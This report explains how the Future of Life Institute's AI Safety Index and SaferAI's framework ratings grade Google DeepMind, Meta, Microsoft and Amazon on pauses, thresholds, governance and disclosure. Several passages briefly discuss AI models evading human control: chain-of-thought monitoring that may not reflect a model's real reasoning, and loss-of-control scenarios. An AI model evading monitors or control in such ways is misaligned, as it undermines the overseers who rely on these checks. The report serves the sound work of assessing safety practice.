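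FLI does not quote Google DeepMind's or Meta's old or new pause commitments in its findings, so the charge against them is plausible but rests on the reviewers' reading of the frameworks. FLI is more specific about Anthropic, which replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The earlier promises also had limits, since Meta's applied only if it could not mitigate the risk.

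FLI's findings include no reply from either company. The closest thing to one is a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that he would support a pause. FLI gives such statements little credit, arguing that the pauses AI leaders have endorsed would begin only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

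The reviewers want a commitment to pause that holds whatever competitors do, because if every company waits for the others, nobody stops. Outsiders could also check such a commitment more easily, since they wouldn't have to judge whether rivals' safeguards were good enough to trigger a pause. The serious argument for making a pause depend on competitors is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, leaving the world no safer.

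The charge may have contributed to Google DeepMind's drop in Safety Frameworks, but it did not determine the grades by itself, since Meta faced the same charge and rose in that domain.

### Existential Safety

Google DeepMind's D is just below the best grade in this domain, the D+ given to Anthropic and OpenAI. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three companies, but scored them above the rest because they have done more safety research and given more support to outside researchers. FLI describes Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its models as a constructive attempt, though the reviewers judged all such attempts in the industry "entirely inadequate".

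Some reviewers doubt that the most popular lines of research could keep a highly capable model under control, even if the research succeeded. One reviewer said of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, that "detection is not prevention", because developers might discover that a model had a dangerous goal without knowing how to remove it. The same reviewer thought that looking only inside the model ignores the circumstances in which people use it. Monitoring a model's written reasoning also drew criticism, since what the model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. This criticism applies to Google DeepMind's tests of whether people can follow Gemini's written reasoning. A company could publish more of this research and still not satisfy these reviewers.

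Meta has received an F in this domain in all three editions since July 2025. In that edition, FLI told it to "significantly increase investment in technical safety research", especially on safeguards that survive when others modify an open model. In 2026, reviewers welcomed Meta's initial engagement with the most severe risks, and FLI listed the loss-of-control provisions in Meta's new framework among the industry's constructive attempts. In the framework, Meta specifies two loss-of-control outcomes in which a critical control mechanism fails, and tests whether a model has both the ability and the tendency to cause them. Meta now has better plans for detecting a problem, but reviewers also look for a credible strategy and a body of research. Meta's score may have risen without reaching the 0.7 needed for a D-.

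### Governance and Accountability

Neither company has published its whistleblowing policy, although FLI urged both to do so in July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in the 2026 edition that have done so. FLI puts Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that shared details through the survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Reviewers gave credit for features like anonymous reporting and protection against retaliation, but even the best policies scored at or near zero on how a company investigates a complaint and checks that the system works.

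Google DeepMind's C- reflects its record as well as its policy. One reviewer cited "retaliation complaints and employee dissent over military contracts". In April 2026, about 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked the company not to deepen its AI work with the Pentagon. Google had dismissed more than 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Those dismissals concerned a dispute about customers and don't show that the company punishes people who report a dangerous model, but employees with a safety concern may still conclude that it does.

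The contrast between policy and conduct is sharper at Meta. FLI calls the quality scores for its whistleblowing policy "reasonable", but reviewers marked the company down for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and for other cases of suppressing dissent. In such an agreement, someone, often a departing employee, promises not to criticise the company. Enforcing one can undo much of the benefit of a whistleblowing policy, because former employees are among the people most able to describe safety problems in public. Meta's grade still rose from a D to a D+, which suggests its survey answers about the policy outweighed its record for at least some reviewers.

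### Information Sharing

Google DeepMind has a B- here, its best grade in the 2026 edition. It received this grade even though it doesn't publish its system prompts or a behaviour specification (a document explaining how a company wants its models to behave). OpenAI, which does publish a specification, has the same grade.

Reviewers were most critical of the gap between what Hassabis says about AI risk and how Google acts in politics. One described the company as "largely uncooperative on policy". FLI had already advised better coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team in July 2025, and in December it asked the company to lobby less against state laws on AI safety. The published comments on Google DeepMind are mostly negative, so they do not explain why its grade rose from a C to a B-.

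Meta received a D+, up from a D- in December 2025. Meta does not publish its system prompts or a behaviour specification either, and reviewers described its disclosure record as weak and its stance toward safety regulation as adversarial. They did notice that the company has talked differently about the risks of advanced AI since a leadership reshuffle. Meta also answered FLI's survey for the first time, as FLI had recommended in the previous edition.

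### What lifted Meta from an F to a D+

Meta's grade first rose, from an F to a D, between the December 2024 and July 2025 editions. FLI had revised the indicators, so some of the rise may not be due to anything Meta did. But by July 2025 Meta had also published its first safety framework, for which FLI gave it a D+. That grade added about 0.2 points to Meta's overall score, and a zero in the same domain would have left Meta with a D- overall.

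The rise from a D to a D+ came a year later and is easier to trace. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta gained 0.6 grade points in Information Sharing, 0.4 in Safety Frameworks, and 0.3 each in Risk Assessment and in Governance and Accountability. It lost 0.6 in Current Harms. Dividing the net gain by the six domains gives a rise of 0.17, close to the 0.22 in the published scores. (The letters give only an approximate figure because of the rounding.)

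Most of Meta's improvement came from a new framework, a detailed report on Muse Spark and answers to the survey. The framework and the tests are real changes in what Meta does, but the survey answers may not be. Meta did worse in the domain that deals most directly with how its products affect the people who use them.

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth more because two rivals' scores fell than because its own rose. xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) fell from 1.12 to 0.88. Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10.

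## How does SaferAI turn a safety framework into a percentage?

SaferAI divides a safety framework into 65 criteria, marks each one from 0% to 100%, and combines the marks using fixed weights. Reviewers for the Index have no such formula. Stelling and colleagues publish the weights, a checklist for each criterion and a reason for each mark, so a company that disputes its score can find the mark it objects to. Choosing a mark still takes judgement, and SaferAI has changed some marks for frameworks that apparently hadn't changed.

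### Where the criteria come from

SaferAI took its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues, who adapted methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the four people behind the ratings also helped write the paper. Its central idea is that a company should decide in advance how much risk it will accept, then show that its safeguards keep the risk below that level.

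A company first has to identify the risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for new dangers instead of checking for known ones. The company then works out how each risk could lead to harm, sets its risk tolerance and translates it into measurable thresholds. It puts safeguards in place and keeps checking that they work. Throughout, it should be clear who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

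SaferAI groups the criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score.

| Dimension | Criteria | What counts within it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, risk modelling 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, turning it into thresholds 65% |
| Risk treatment | 21 | Safeguards 50%, monitoring 50% |
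| Risk governance | 20 | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% |

The weights reflect SaferAI's view of what matters most for managing risk, and they vary widely. Covering the main risks in the research literature counts for 5% of the overall score, while promising not to interfere with what outside testers report counts for less than 0.2%. None of the twelve companies makes that promise.

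It is debatable whether a young industry should have to meet the standards of much older ones. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies need to be more careful than those industries were at first. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, but an AI catastrophe might be too large or permanent to learn from in time. They acknowledge that some of their criteria may require methods that don't exist yet.

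The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best mark on every criterion. In the revised ratings, it is 75% for risk governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. An AI company could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had, but estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is much harder. A low mark for governance is therefore better evidence of neglect than a low mark for risk analysis.

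### How SaferAI chooses a mark

For each criterion, the scorer chooses one of seven marks.

| Mark | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing on the subject |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Signs of early planning, but few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | A thorough approach with minor gaps |
| 90% | A complete, mature approach that allows for unusual cases |
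| 100% | An exemplary approach that meets the highest possible standard |

The steps between marks are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think that distinguishing a bare mention from no mention takes precision, while distinctions in the middle are rougher. A scorer who hesitates between "few details" and "important gaps" therefore has to choose between marks 25 points apart.

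The checklists narrow the choice of mark. To get a high mark for its policy on pausing, a company has to commit to stopping development or deployment whenever it can't show that its safeguards meet the required standard. It also has to explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use. Some checklists also cap the mark. For example, a company that only has a process for gathering evidence about its security measures can't get more than 50% for proof that they are sufficient.

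SaferAI gives a company a lower mark for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will". In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would update a model's safety case through red-teaming and revisions to its threat models. In the third version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". SaferAI lowered the company's mark for monitoring its safeguards, partly because of this change.

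The argument for marking this strictly is that a framework should bind a company in advance, since the pressure to release a model may be strongest when the company has to decide. Outsiders also can't hold a company to a statement that it may or may not act. Stelling and colleagues accept that there is a case for flexibility, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best.

In a few cases, SaferAI scores a company in two ways and counts the higher score. It does this for the security measures that protect a model's weights and for the safeguards against misuse. The first score for each is a weighted average, with 60% based on how precisely the company defines its measures and 40% on proof that they are sufficient. The second is the company's mark for having third parties verify the measures.

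Amazon, for example, has 90% for defining its security measures and 50% for proof, which gives it 74%. Its 0% for outside verification does not lower its score. No company has yet gained from the rule, since none of the twelve scores higher for outside verification than its average for the other two criteria.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions, and another scored risk governance. Two others then reviewed the marks and the reasons for them, and the group revised the marks until little disagreement remained. Having one person mark all twelve companies on a criterion should make the comparisons more consistent. But the reviewers started from marks that a colleague had already justified, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had scored the frameworks independently.

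### Risk indicators and control indicators

Much of the risk analysis dimension concerns pairs of thresholds that work as if-then rules. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, usually how good a model is at a dangerous task. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If a model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the matching control threshold.

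Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model causes more than $500 million in economic damage. It studies how criminals could use the model and concludes that the risk could exceed this limit once the model solves 60% of a set of realistic hacking challenges, so it sets the risk threshold at 60%. It also calculates that the risk would stay within the limit if its safeguards defeated 99.9% of attempts to trick the model into helping, so it sets the control threshold at 99.9%. It then has to choose safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, and show by experiment that they meet the control threshold, and it pauses if they don't.

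SaferAI marks each part of this chain separately. A company that lists its filters and monitoring tools can get credit for its safeguards, but it gets little for control indicators unless it also states how well those tools have to work. SaferAI also checks whether the company has shown that each pair of thresholds would keep the risk within the company's tolerance.

Control thresholds come in three kinds. Containment thresholds concern theft of a model's weights, and deployment thresholds concern misuse by people. Assurance thresholds concern danger from the model's own actions, and they set how strong the evidence must be that a capable model won't cause harm.

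Companies mostly describe their thresholds in words. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, for example, serve as risk thresholds, and the security levels it assigns to them serve as containment thresholds. SaferAI has separate criteria for describing a threshold and for quantifying it, so a company with clear descriptions but no numbers gets only part of the credit.

### A worked example: setting a risk tolerance

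In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published SaferAI's marks for five companies as evidence for the Index. The table shows how the marks for Meta and Google DeepMind produce their scores for setting a risk tolerance.

| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Defines its tolerance at least in words | 90% | 10% |
| Attaches probabilities to it | 0% | 0% |
| Gives both probability and severity as numbers | 0% | 0% |
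| Average of these three marks | 30% | 3.3% |
| Average multiplied by its 80% weight | 24% | 2.7% |
| Process for setting the tolerance (20% weight) | 0% | 0% |
| Score for setting a risk tolerance | 24% | 3% |

The last 20% depends on whether the company consults the public or regulators about its risk tolerance, and whether it justifies accepting more risk than other industries do. Neither company scored any points on this part.

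Meta received 90% for describing its risk tolerance in words, but its combined score was only 24%. Even a perfect description without numbers or consultation would score just 27%, because two of the three main criteria require numbers. xAI also received 90% for its description, but it gave figures too, which earned it 75% and 50% on the other two criteria and a combined score of 57%.

This score makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension, which is a quarter of the total. Meta's 24% therefore added about 2.1 points to its overall score, and Google DeepMind's 3% added about 0.2.

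Some published scores do not match the weighted average of their parts. For risk indicators, verbal thresholds count for 45%, numerical thresholds for 45%, and tracking of outside threats for 10%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 90% for verbal thresholds and 0% for outside threats, but got 50%, 25% and 10% respectively for numerical thresholds. Their weighted averages are about 63%, 52% and 45%, yet all three have a published score of 51%. Meta's published score is 33%, although its weighted average is 24%.

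A similar error remains in the revised ratings. Correcting it would have lowered Meta's July score for risk analysis by about two points and its overall score by about half a point, so it matters little for comparing companies. But because of the error, companies got too little credit for putting numbers on their thresholds, which SaferAI wants to encourage.

### Why SaferAI stopped using other documents

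SaferAI stopped counting model cards and research papers after its October 2024 ratings, mainly to be fair to smaller companies. A large developer publishes far more than a small one, so it has more chances to mention a good practice. Model cards also vary widely in detail, even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

SaferAI also wanted to rate lasting commitments rather than one-off examples of good practice. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company's 2022 paper on open-ended red-teaming. If the company's current framework doesn't mention the practice, it is unclear whether the company still deserves credit for it.

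A company can therefore do something well, report it in detail in a model card and still get no credit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some companies would score higher if other documents counted. They chose to judge less material more rigorously and, judging by the detail of their marks, largely succeeded.

Converting the 2024 scores out of 5 into percentages does not make them comparable with the 2025 scores, because SaferAI changed the documents and criteria it used as well as the scale. The best score was 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, in October 2024 and 35% in December 2025, but this drop does not show that companies got worse.

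### Why the scores for risk analysis fell after July 2025

Stelling and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they keep their method fixed so readers can follow each company's progress. Yet both companies' scores for risk analysis and evaluation have fallen considerably since July 2025.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | Revised ratings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 36% | 30% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 31% | 18% | 21% |

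The weights within this dimension stayed the same, but the criteria changed. Several criteria that required thresholds for "most" risks in July required them for "all" risks by December. SaferAI also changed the list of criteria, which the Future of Life Institute numbered up to 66 in July and up to 65 in December. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists five criteria on unknown risks, which SaferAI later merged into two. The promise of a fixed method can therefore apply only from December 2025 onward.

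There is a partial explanation for Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new version of its framework on 22 September 2025 and said that it covered risk assessment in more detail. Stelling and colleagues found that some of its thresholds had become less precise. For example, the company had previously defined one threshold for AI research as roughly doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

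Google DeepMind's mark for verbal risk thresholds fell from 90% to 25%, which accounts for about half of its ten-point drop in risk analysis. Even this fall may not be entirely due to the new framework, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's marks on the same criterion fell from 90% to 50%, although Stelling and colleagues list no changes to either company's framework in this period. The stricter wording probably lowered all three marks.

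The other half of the drop comes from the criterion on whether pairs of thresholds keep risk within the company's tolerance. Google DeepMind's mark fell from 90% in July to 25% in December, then rose to 50% in the revised ratings. The wording of this criterion didn't change, and Stelling and colleagues don't mention it when they list the effects of the new framework.

Meta's drop is harder to explain. Stelling and colleagues name only Google DeepMind and xAI as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, and Meta did not replace its own until April 2026. Most of Meta's nine-point drop comes from two criteria that SaferAI had not reworded. Its mark for its policy on pausing fell from 90% to 75% and then to 50%, which accounts for more than half of the drop. Its mark on the criterion for pairs of thresholds fell from 50% to 25%, which accounts for most of the rest.

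Stelling and colleagues give no reason for the drop in Meta's score. SaferAI may have applied its checklists more strictly, or its reviewers may have persuaded the scorer that the earlier marks were too generous. The drop is therefore not evidence that Meta weakened its framework in 2025. Comparisons between companies within one edition are more reliable, since SaferAI at least marked them all against the same criteria.

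## What has SaferAI found at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon?

All four companies score about a fifth of the available marks for their safety frameworks. The table shows their results in the 2026 revision of the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, which cover twelve companies.

| | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon | Median of the twelve | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
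| Overall | 21% | 20% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 13% | 16% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | 28% | 23% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% | 25% | 21% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

These scores predate the frameworks that Google DeepMind and Meta issued in April 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its current scores may differ, especially for those two companies.

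The order of the four companies means little. Averaging the dimension scores puts Meta at about 21.3% and Google DeepMind at 20.5%. If SaferAI raised one company's score for covering known risks from 50% to 75%, that company's overall score would rise by 1.25 points, more than the gap between the two, even though the criterion is worth only 5% of the total. The dimension scores are more useful because the four companies have quite different strengths.

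### Meta

Meta has the highest score of the twelve for risk modelling, 41%, because it publishes concrete scenarios of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In one of them, a model breaks into a large company's well-protected network without human help, gains wider access, moves from machine to machine, and steals trade secrets or demands a ransom. The attack might cost much less than criminals charge for the same work. Meta also names an ability that would make this possible, solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional, so readers can see why Meta would test for it.

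Meta also does best at describing the harm it wants to prevent. It lists catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, and gets 75% for this. But it doesn't say how likely an outcome would have to be to become unacceptable, so its combined score for setting a risk tolerance is only 22%, which is still the highest of the twelve.

Meta's plans to look for new dangers after releasing a model are another strength. It describes workshops and threat-modelling exercises, and commits to designing new tests if these reveal a new scenario. Meta gets 75% for adding new risks to its assessments. However, the process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could miss models that are dangerous at lower levels of ability.

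Meta is much vaguer about safeguards. It says that only "a small number of experts" would have access to a model at its critical level. It gets 75% for stating how secure its models must be, but 10% for the security measures themselves, because it says so little about how it would achieve that security. It also gets 10% for its thresholds for misuse safeguards, which only have to reduce risk to undefined "moderate levels". Meta commits to stress-testing some safeguards, but only for models that it isn't considering for external release, which is strange because released models are the ones that outsiders can attack.

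### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the only one of the twelve companies that covers all four areas of risk SaferAI looks for: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and automated AI research. It also tracks instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out indirect steps toward a goal, which could include evading human control. But it scores only 43% for known risks, which is the average of two marks. These must be 75% for covering the risks and 10% for explaining why it excluded others, because no other pair on SaferAI's scale gives that average.

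Meta and Google DeepMind have almost the same score for risk identification. Google DeepMind covers more risks than Meta but says less about how they could lead to harm. Given SaferAI's weights, Google DeepMind must have scored less than 15% for risk modelling, and Meta less than 20% for known risks.

The most developed part of Google DeepMind's framework is the link between a model's abilities and the security it needs. For most of its Critical Capability Levels, the company recommends one of RAND's security levels and gives reasons. It argues, for example, that a model that is very good at AI research needs stronger protection because someone who stole it could use it to build even more powerful models. The company gets 75% for describing these security thresholds and 50%, the highest mark of the twelve, for showing that its thresholds would keep risk acceptable.

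It also gets 50% for putting numbers on its security thresholds, which looks generous. RAND's levels are numbered, but the numbers label categories and don't measure how often an attack would succeed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and principles in the April 2026 version, but not the concrete measures RAND recommends.

SaferAI gives Google DeepMind only 10% for describing its risk tolerance. The company says that a Critical Capability Level brings a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". It sets no standard of acceptable risk for misalignment because it regards its misalignment thresholds as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". It is still researching what to do about a model that reaches the highest of these thresholds. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the company will be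 ready in time, though its caution is understandable when nobody has a proven solution.

Google DeepMind's lowest dimension score is 12%, for risk governance. Only two smaller developers, Magic and Cohere, score lower. Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, and gets 10% for explaining how its governance works. It gets 25% for disclosing risks to the public, partly because its framework doesn't commit it to publishing model cards. It does publish them, but SaferAI gives credit only for the commitment.

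### Microsoft

Microsoft has the best governance score of the four. It is the only one of the twelve companies that explicitly assigns responsibility for risks, which falls to designated senior executives (75%). It also has the highest marks for internal audit (50%) and for explaining its governance to outsiders (90%). It scores 75% for letting employees report concerns about the framework anonymously and protecting them from retaliation.

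Much of this comes from procedures that Microsoft already had for the rest of its business. The company says its framework is subject to these procedures, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues find it unclear whether the auditors would examine the AI risks and safeguards or only check that staff had followed the rules. They have a similar doubt about Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, whose duties the framework doesn't clearly define.

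Microsoft also does relatively well on testing. It gets 75% for elicitation because it recognises that its tests should match what a realistic attacker could get out of a model. It commits to retesting models at least every six months, since fine-tuning and new software tools can make an existing model more capable. It gets 64% for the results, and commits to publishing information about each model's capabilities and limits. Its 28% for risk treatment is the highest of the four companies, partly because of these practices and its specific security measures for high-risk models.

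Microsoft's 7% for risk identification is the joint lowest of the twelve. It publishes no detailed threat scenarios, barely explains why it excludes some risks, and has no process for finding new ones. Its mark for covering known risks must also be 25% or less, because 50% there alone would have given it 10% for risk identification. This limits the value of its testing, since a company can only design tests for risks it has thought of.

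### Amazon

Amazon has the highest score of the twelve for protecting models from theft, 74%. It spends nearly three pages of its framework on security, including the encryption standards it uses. It verifies some of its protections with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system behaves as intended. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it probably had much of this security in place before it wrote a framework for AI.

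Protection against theft does little to stop a customer from misusing a model. Amazon lists safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and output monitoring, but doesn't say which ones apply at which level of capability. It commits to testing models again with the safeguards in place. SaferAI gives Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft 25% each for showing that their safeguards are sufficient, and no company scored higher.

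Amazon explains clearly whom the evaluation team tells if a model exceeds one of its thresholds: the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. SaferAI scores this at 50%. The arrangement should get bad news to senior people quickly, but one of them leads the team that built the model, and Amazon doesn't describe an executive risk officer who could challenge that person's judgement.

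Amazon gets 75% for sharing information about threats with other developers and government agencies. Its weakest dimension is risk identification, at 11%. Like Microsoft, it publishes no detailed threat scenarios.

### What is weak at all four companies

None of the four commits to searching for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Nine of the twelve companies score 0% on this, and the other three score at most 10%. Amazon comes close by suggesting that red-teaming may reveal new risks, but it doesn't promise to look for them. Meta's exercises after a model's release partly fill this gap, though by then the model is already in use.

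The low marks are hard to excuse by calling the standard impossible. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a programme for identifying new categories of risk. OpenAI later dropped the programme, so the practice no longer counts toward the peer ceiling.

All twelve companies score below 25% on stating a risk tolerance, and none says what probability of a given harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders can't see that level or notice if it rises.

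A company that can only guess at probabilities has a good reason not to publish precise ones, but it can still say how much harm counts as severe. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Life Institute notes that California's SB 53 has a similar definition, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Google DeepMind could adopt either definition without new research.

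The third shared weakness is independent oversight. The table compares the four companies' marks with the best mark at any of the twelve.

| Criterion | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | Best mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| Central risk function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% (NVIDIA) |
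| Internal audit | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Risk committee of the board | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| Oversight body outside the board | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |

In industries such as banking, these roles separate the people who assess a risk from those who profit from taking it. At most AI companies, the same executives can do both, but OpenAI has a board committee that can review safety decisions and a board that can reverse them.

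These large companies do surprisingly badly here, given their long experience of corporate governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies may not have applied this experience to AI, or may not have written about it in their frameworks. Microsoft's marks show how much credit a company can get just by connecting its AI framework to its existing procedures.

The four companies also leave themselves room to avoid a pause. METR found that all four set conditions for halting deployment, but SaferAI also rates how binding those conditions are. It gives Meta 50%, the joint highest mark, and the other three 25% or less. Meta clearly promises to stop developing a model if safeguards fail, but only when the model would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios.

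### How much they could gain by copying others

Combining the best marks from the twelve frameworks gives a peer ceiling of 54%, which is three times the median and more than two and a half times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that low scores may reflect what companies choose to do more than what is possible.

The four companies can find much of what they need in each other's frameworks, and adopting it requires no scientific advance. Meta gets 10% for its security measures and could learn from Amazon, which gets 74%. Amazon and Microsoft could publish threat scenarios, as Meta does. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon could name the people responsible for risks, as Microsoft does.

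Reaching 54% may not be easy. Sixteen of the 65 best marks come from companies outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers. A company with weaker models can more easily make a demanding promise, because it may never have to keep it. Some of the top marks in governance also belong to G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write. And a provision that works at one company may not suit another.

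Copying would also help more with protection against theft, where the peer ceiling is 74%, than with safeguards against misuse, where it is only 40%. Security teams can draw on decades of experience in protecting computer systems, but nobody has comparable experience in preventing a model from helping people who would misuse it.

### Google DeepMind's weaker revision

In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0. It made its commitment to update safety cases optional, removed a figure from its threshold for AI research, and made the other changes in the table.

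| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Lists four sources of information, including attempts at misuse and further testing | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" |
| Weapons threshold | Gives specifics, such as a self-replicating agent | Refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Hacking thresholds | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One general definition |
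| Internal review | Names three councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | The company may consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors when deciding on deployment |

Removing the names of the councils makes the company less transparent, but the councils may still exist. The vaguer thresholds are more serious because they give the company more freedom to decide that a model hasn't reached them. The provision on competitors could change a decision even if the company followed its framework exactly.

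Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may loosen a commitment because it learned the original was poorly designed, or may simplify a document while improving what it does in practice. They object that Google DeepMind didn't give a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened. They contrast this with Anthropic, which published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so readers knew its reasons even if they disagreed with them.

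The provision on competitors is part of a wider pattern. Google DeepMind judges its Critical Capability Levels partly by comparison with widely available models, and Meta's "uniquely enable" condition has a similar effect. This makes some sense, because withholding a model may do little to protect anyone if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors have weaker safeguards.

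The danger is that each company's standard then depends on everyone else's. If one developer releases a risky model, the next can argue that its own model adds little risk, and the overall risk may rise even though each company followed its own rules. It is therefore safer for a company to treat comparisons with competitors as one consideration among several than as a precondition for acting.

SaferAI found that Google DeepMind made several promises less specific, but its evidence reveals little about whether the company became less careful. SaferAI gives no evidence that Meta, Microsoft or Amazon weakened their commitments.

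### Google DeepMind and Meta since October 2024

Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it by July 2025, as Semafor reported. Meta then had 22% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Two things probably account for most of this reversal. Meta published its first framework in February 2025, so SaferAI had much more to assess. SaferAI had also stopped counting research papers and model cards, which removed an advantage for Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of research. Stelling and colleagues attribute the two companies' relative positions to differences in how their frameworks are worded. Google DeepMind loses marks for writing that it "may" do things, while Meta gains from its detailed scenarios and its plans for monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's fall is therefore not good evidence that its safety work got worse.

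Meta's overall score is one point lower than in July 2025, and Google DeepMind's is unchanged. Google DeepMind's score for risk analysis fell by ten points over the same period, so it must have gained roughly ten points in total across the other three dimensions. SaferAI's list of changes to Google DeepMind's framework includes only weakened commitments, so it doesn't explain these gains. They may come from improvements in the new version or from more generous marking.

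### What the April 2026 frameworks may change

Google DeepMind and Meta have since addressed some of SaferAI's criticisms, judging by the Future of Life Institute's account of their newer frameworks. SaferAI had marked Google DeepMind down for having only one threshold level for most risks, and the company has now added a lower one. But it still doesn't define severe harm and still leaves decisions to an unnamed "appropriate governance function", so its scores for risk tolerance and governance probably haven't risen much.

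Meta has made larger changes in the areas where it was weakest. It now describes specific safeguards against hacking, including limits on how fast people can use a model, identity checks and monitoring for abuse. Meta says these safeguards must withstand the best known techniques for getting around them if it offers a model through its own service. If it releases the weights, the safeguards must withstand attempts to change the model through further training. This is a demanding standard for an open model, because Meta can't add new protections to copies that other people already have.

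Google DeepMind and Meta both now mention risks they haven't yet identified. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether other areas could pose significant or severe risks, but gives no method. Meta plans to use threat modelling to work out whether new capabilities bring new dangers. Meta's plan is more concrete, but it depends on experts thinking of a danger in advance. SaferAI instead wants testers to explore a model for dangers that nobody expected.

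## What do other scorecards say, and why does the Index leave out Microsoft and Amazon?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chooses companies for the Index mainly by how capable their models are, and Microsoft and Amazon probably didn't rank high enough. Several other scorecards cover one or both of them. Microsoft did about as well as Google DeepMind when researchers compared companies' public statements with lists that governments drew up. But it scored only 3% in a website's ratings of how well companies are preparing for catastrophic risks.

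### How FLI chooses companies

For the July 2026 edition, FLI started from the Arena leaderboard as it stood on 11 April 2026. Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A company could qualify for the Index if it had released one of the most capable models available, or if it had done so in the past and was still investing in new frontier systems. FLI used Arena's historical data to see how long each company had stayed near the top.

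FLI also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It seems to keep any company that qualified for the previous edition, although its wording on this point is garbled.

FLI openly made an exception for DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten when FLI made its selection. FLI kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of the company's "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the cut-off.

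FLI doesn't say which consideration led it to include each company, but the regional one is enough to explain Mistral, the only European company in the Index. This was Mistral's first appearance, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and it came last with a score of 0.33. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework doesn't suit how it develops its models, which anyone can download and modify. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to its survey.

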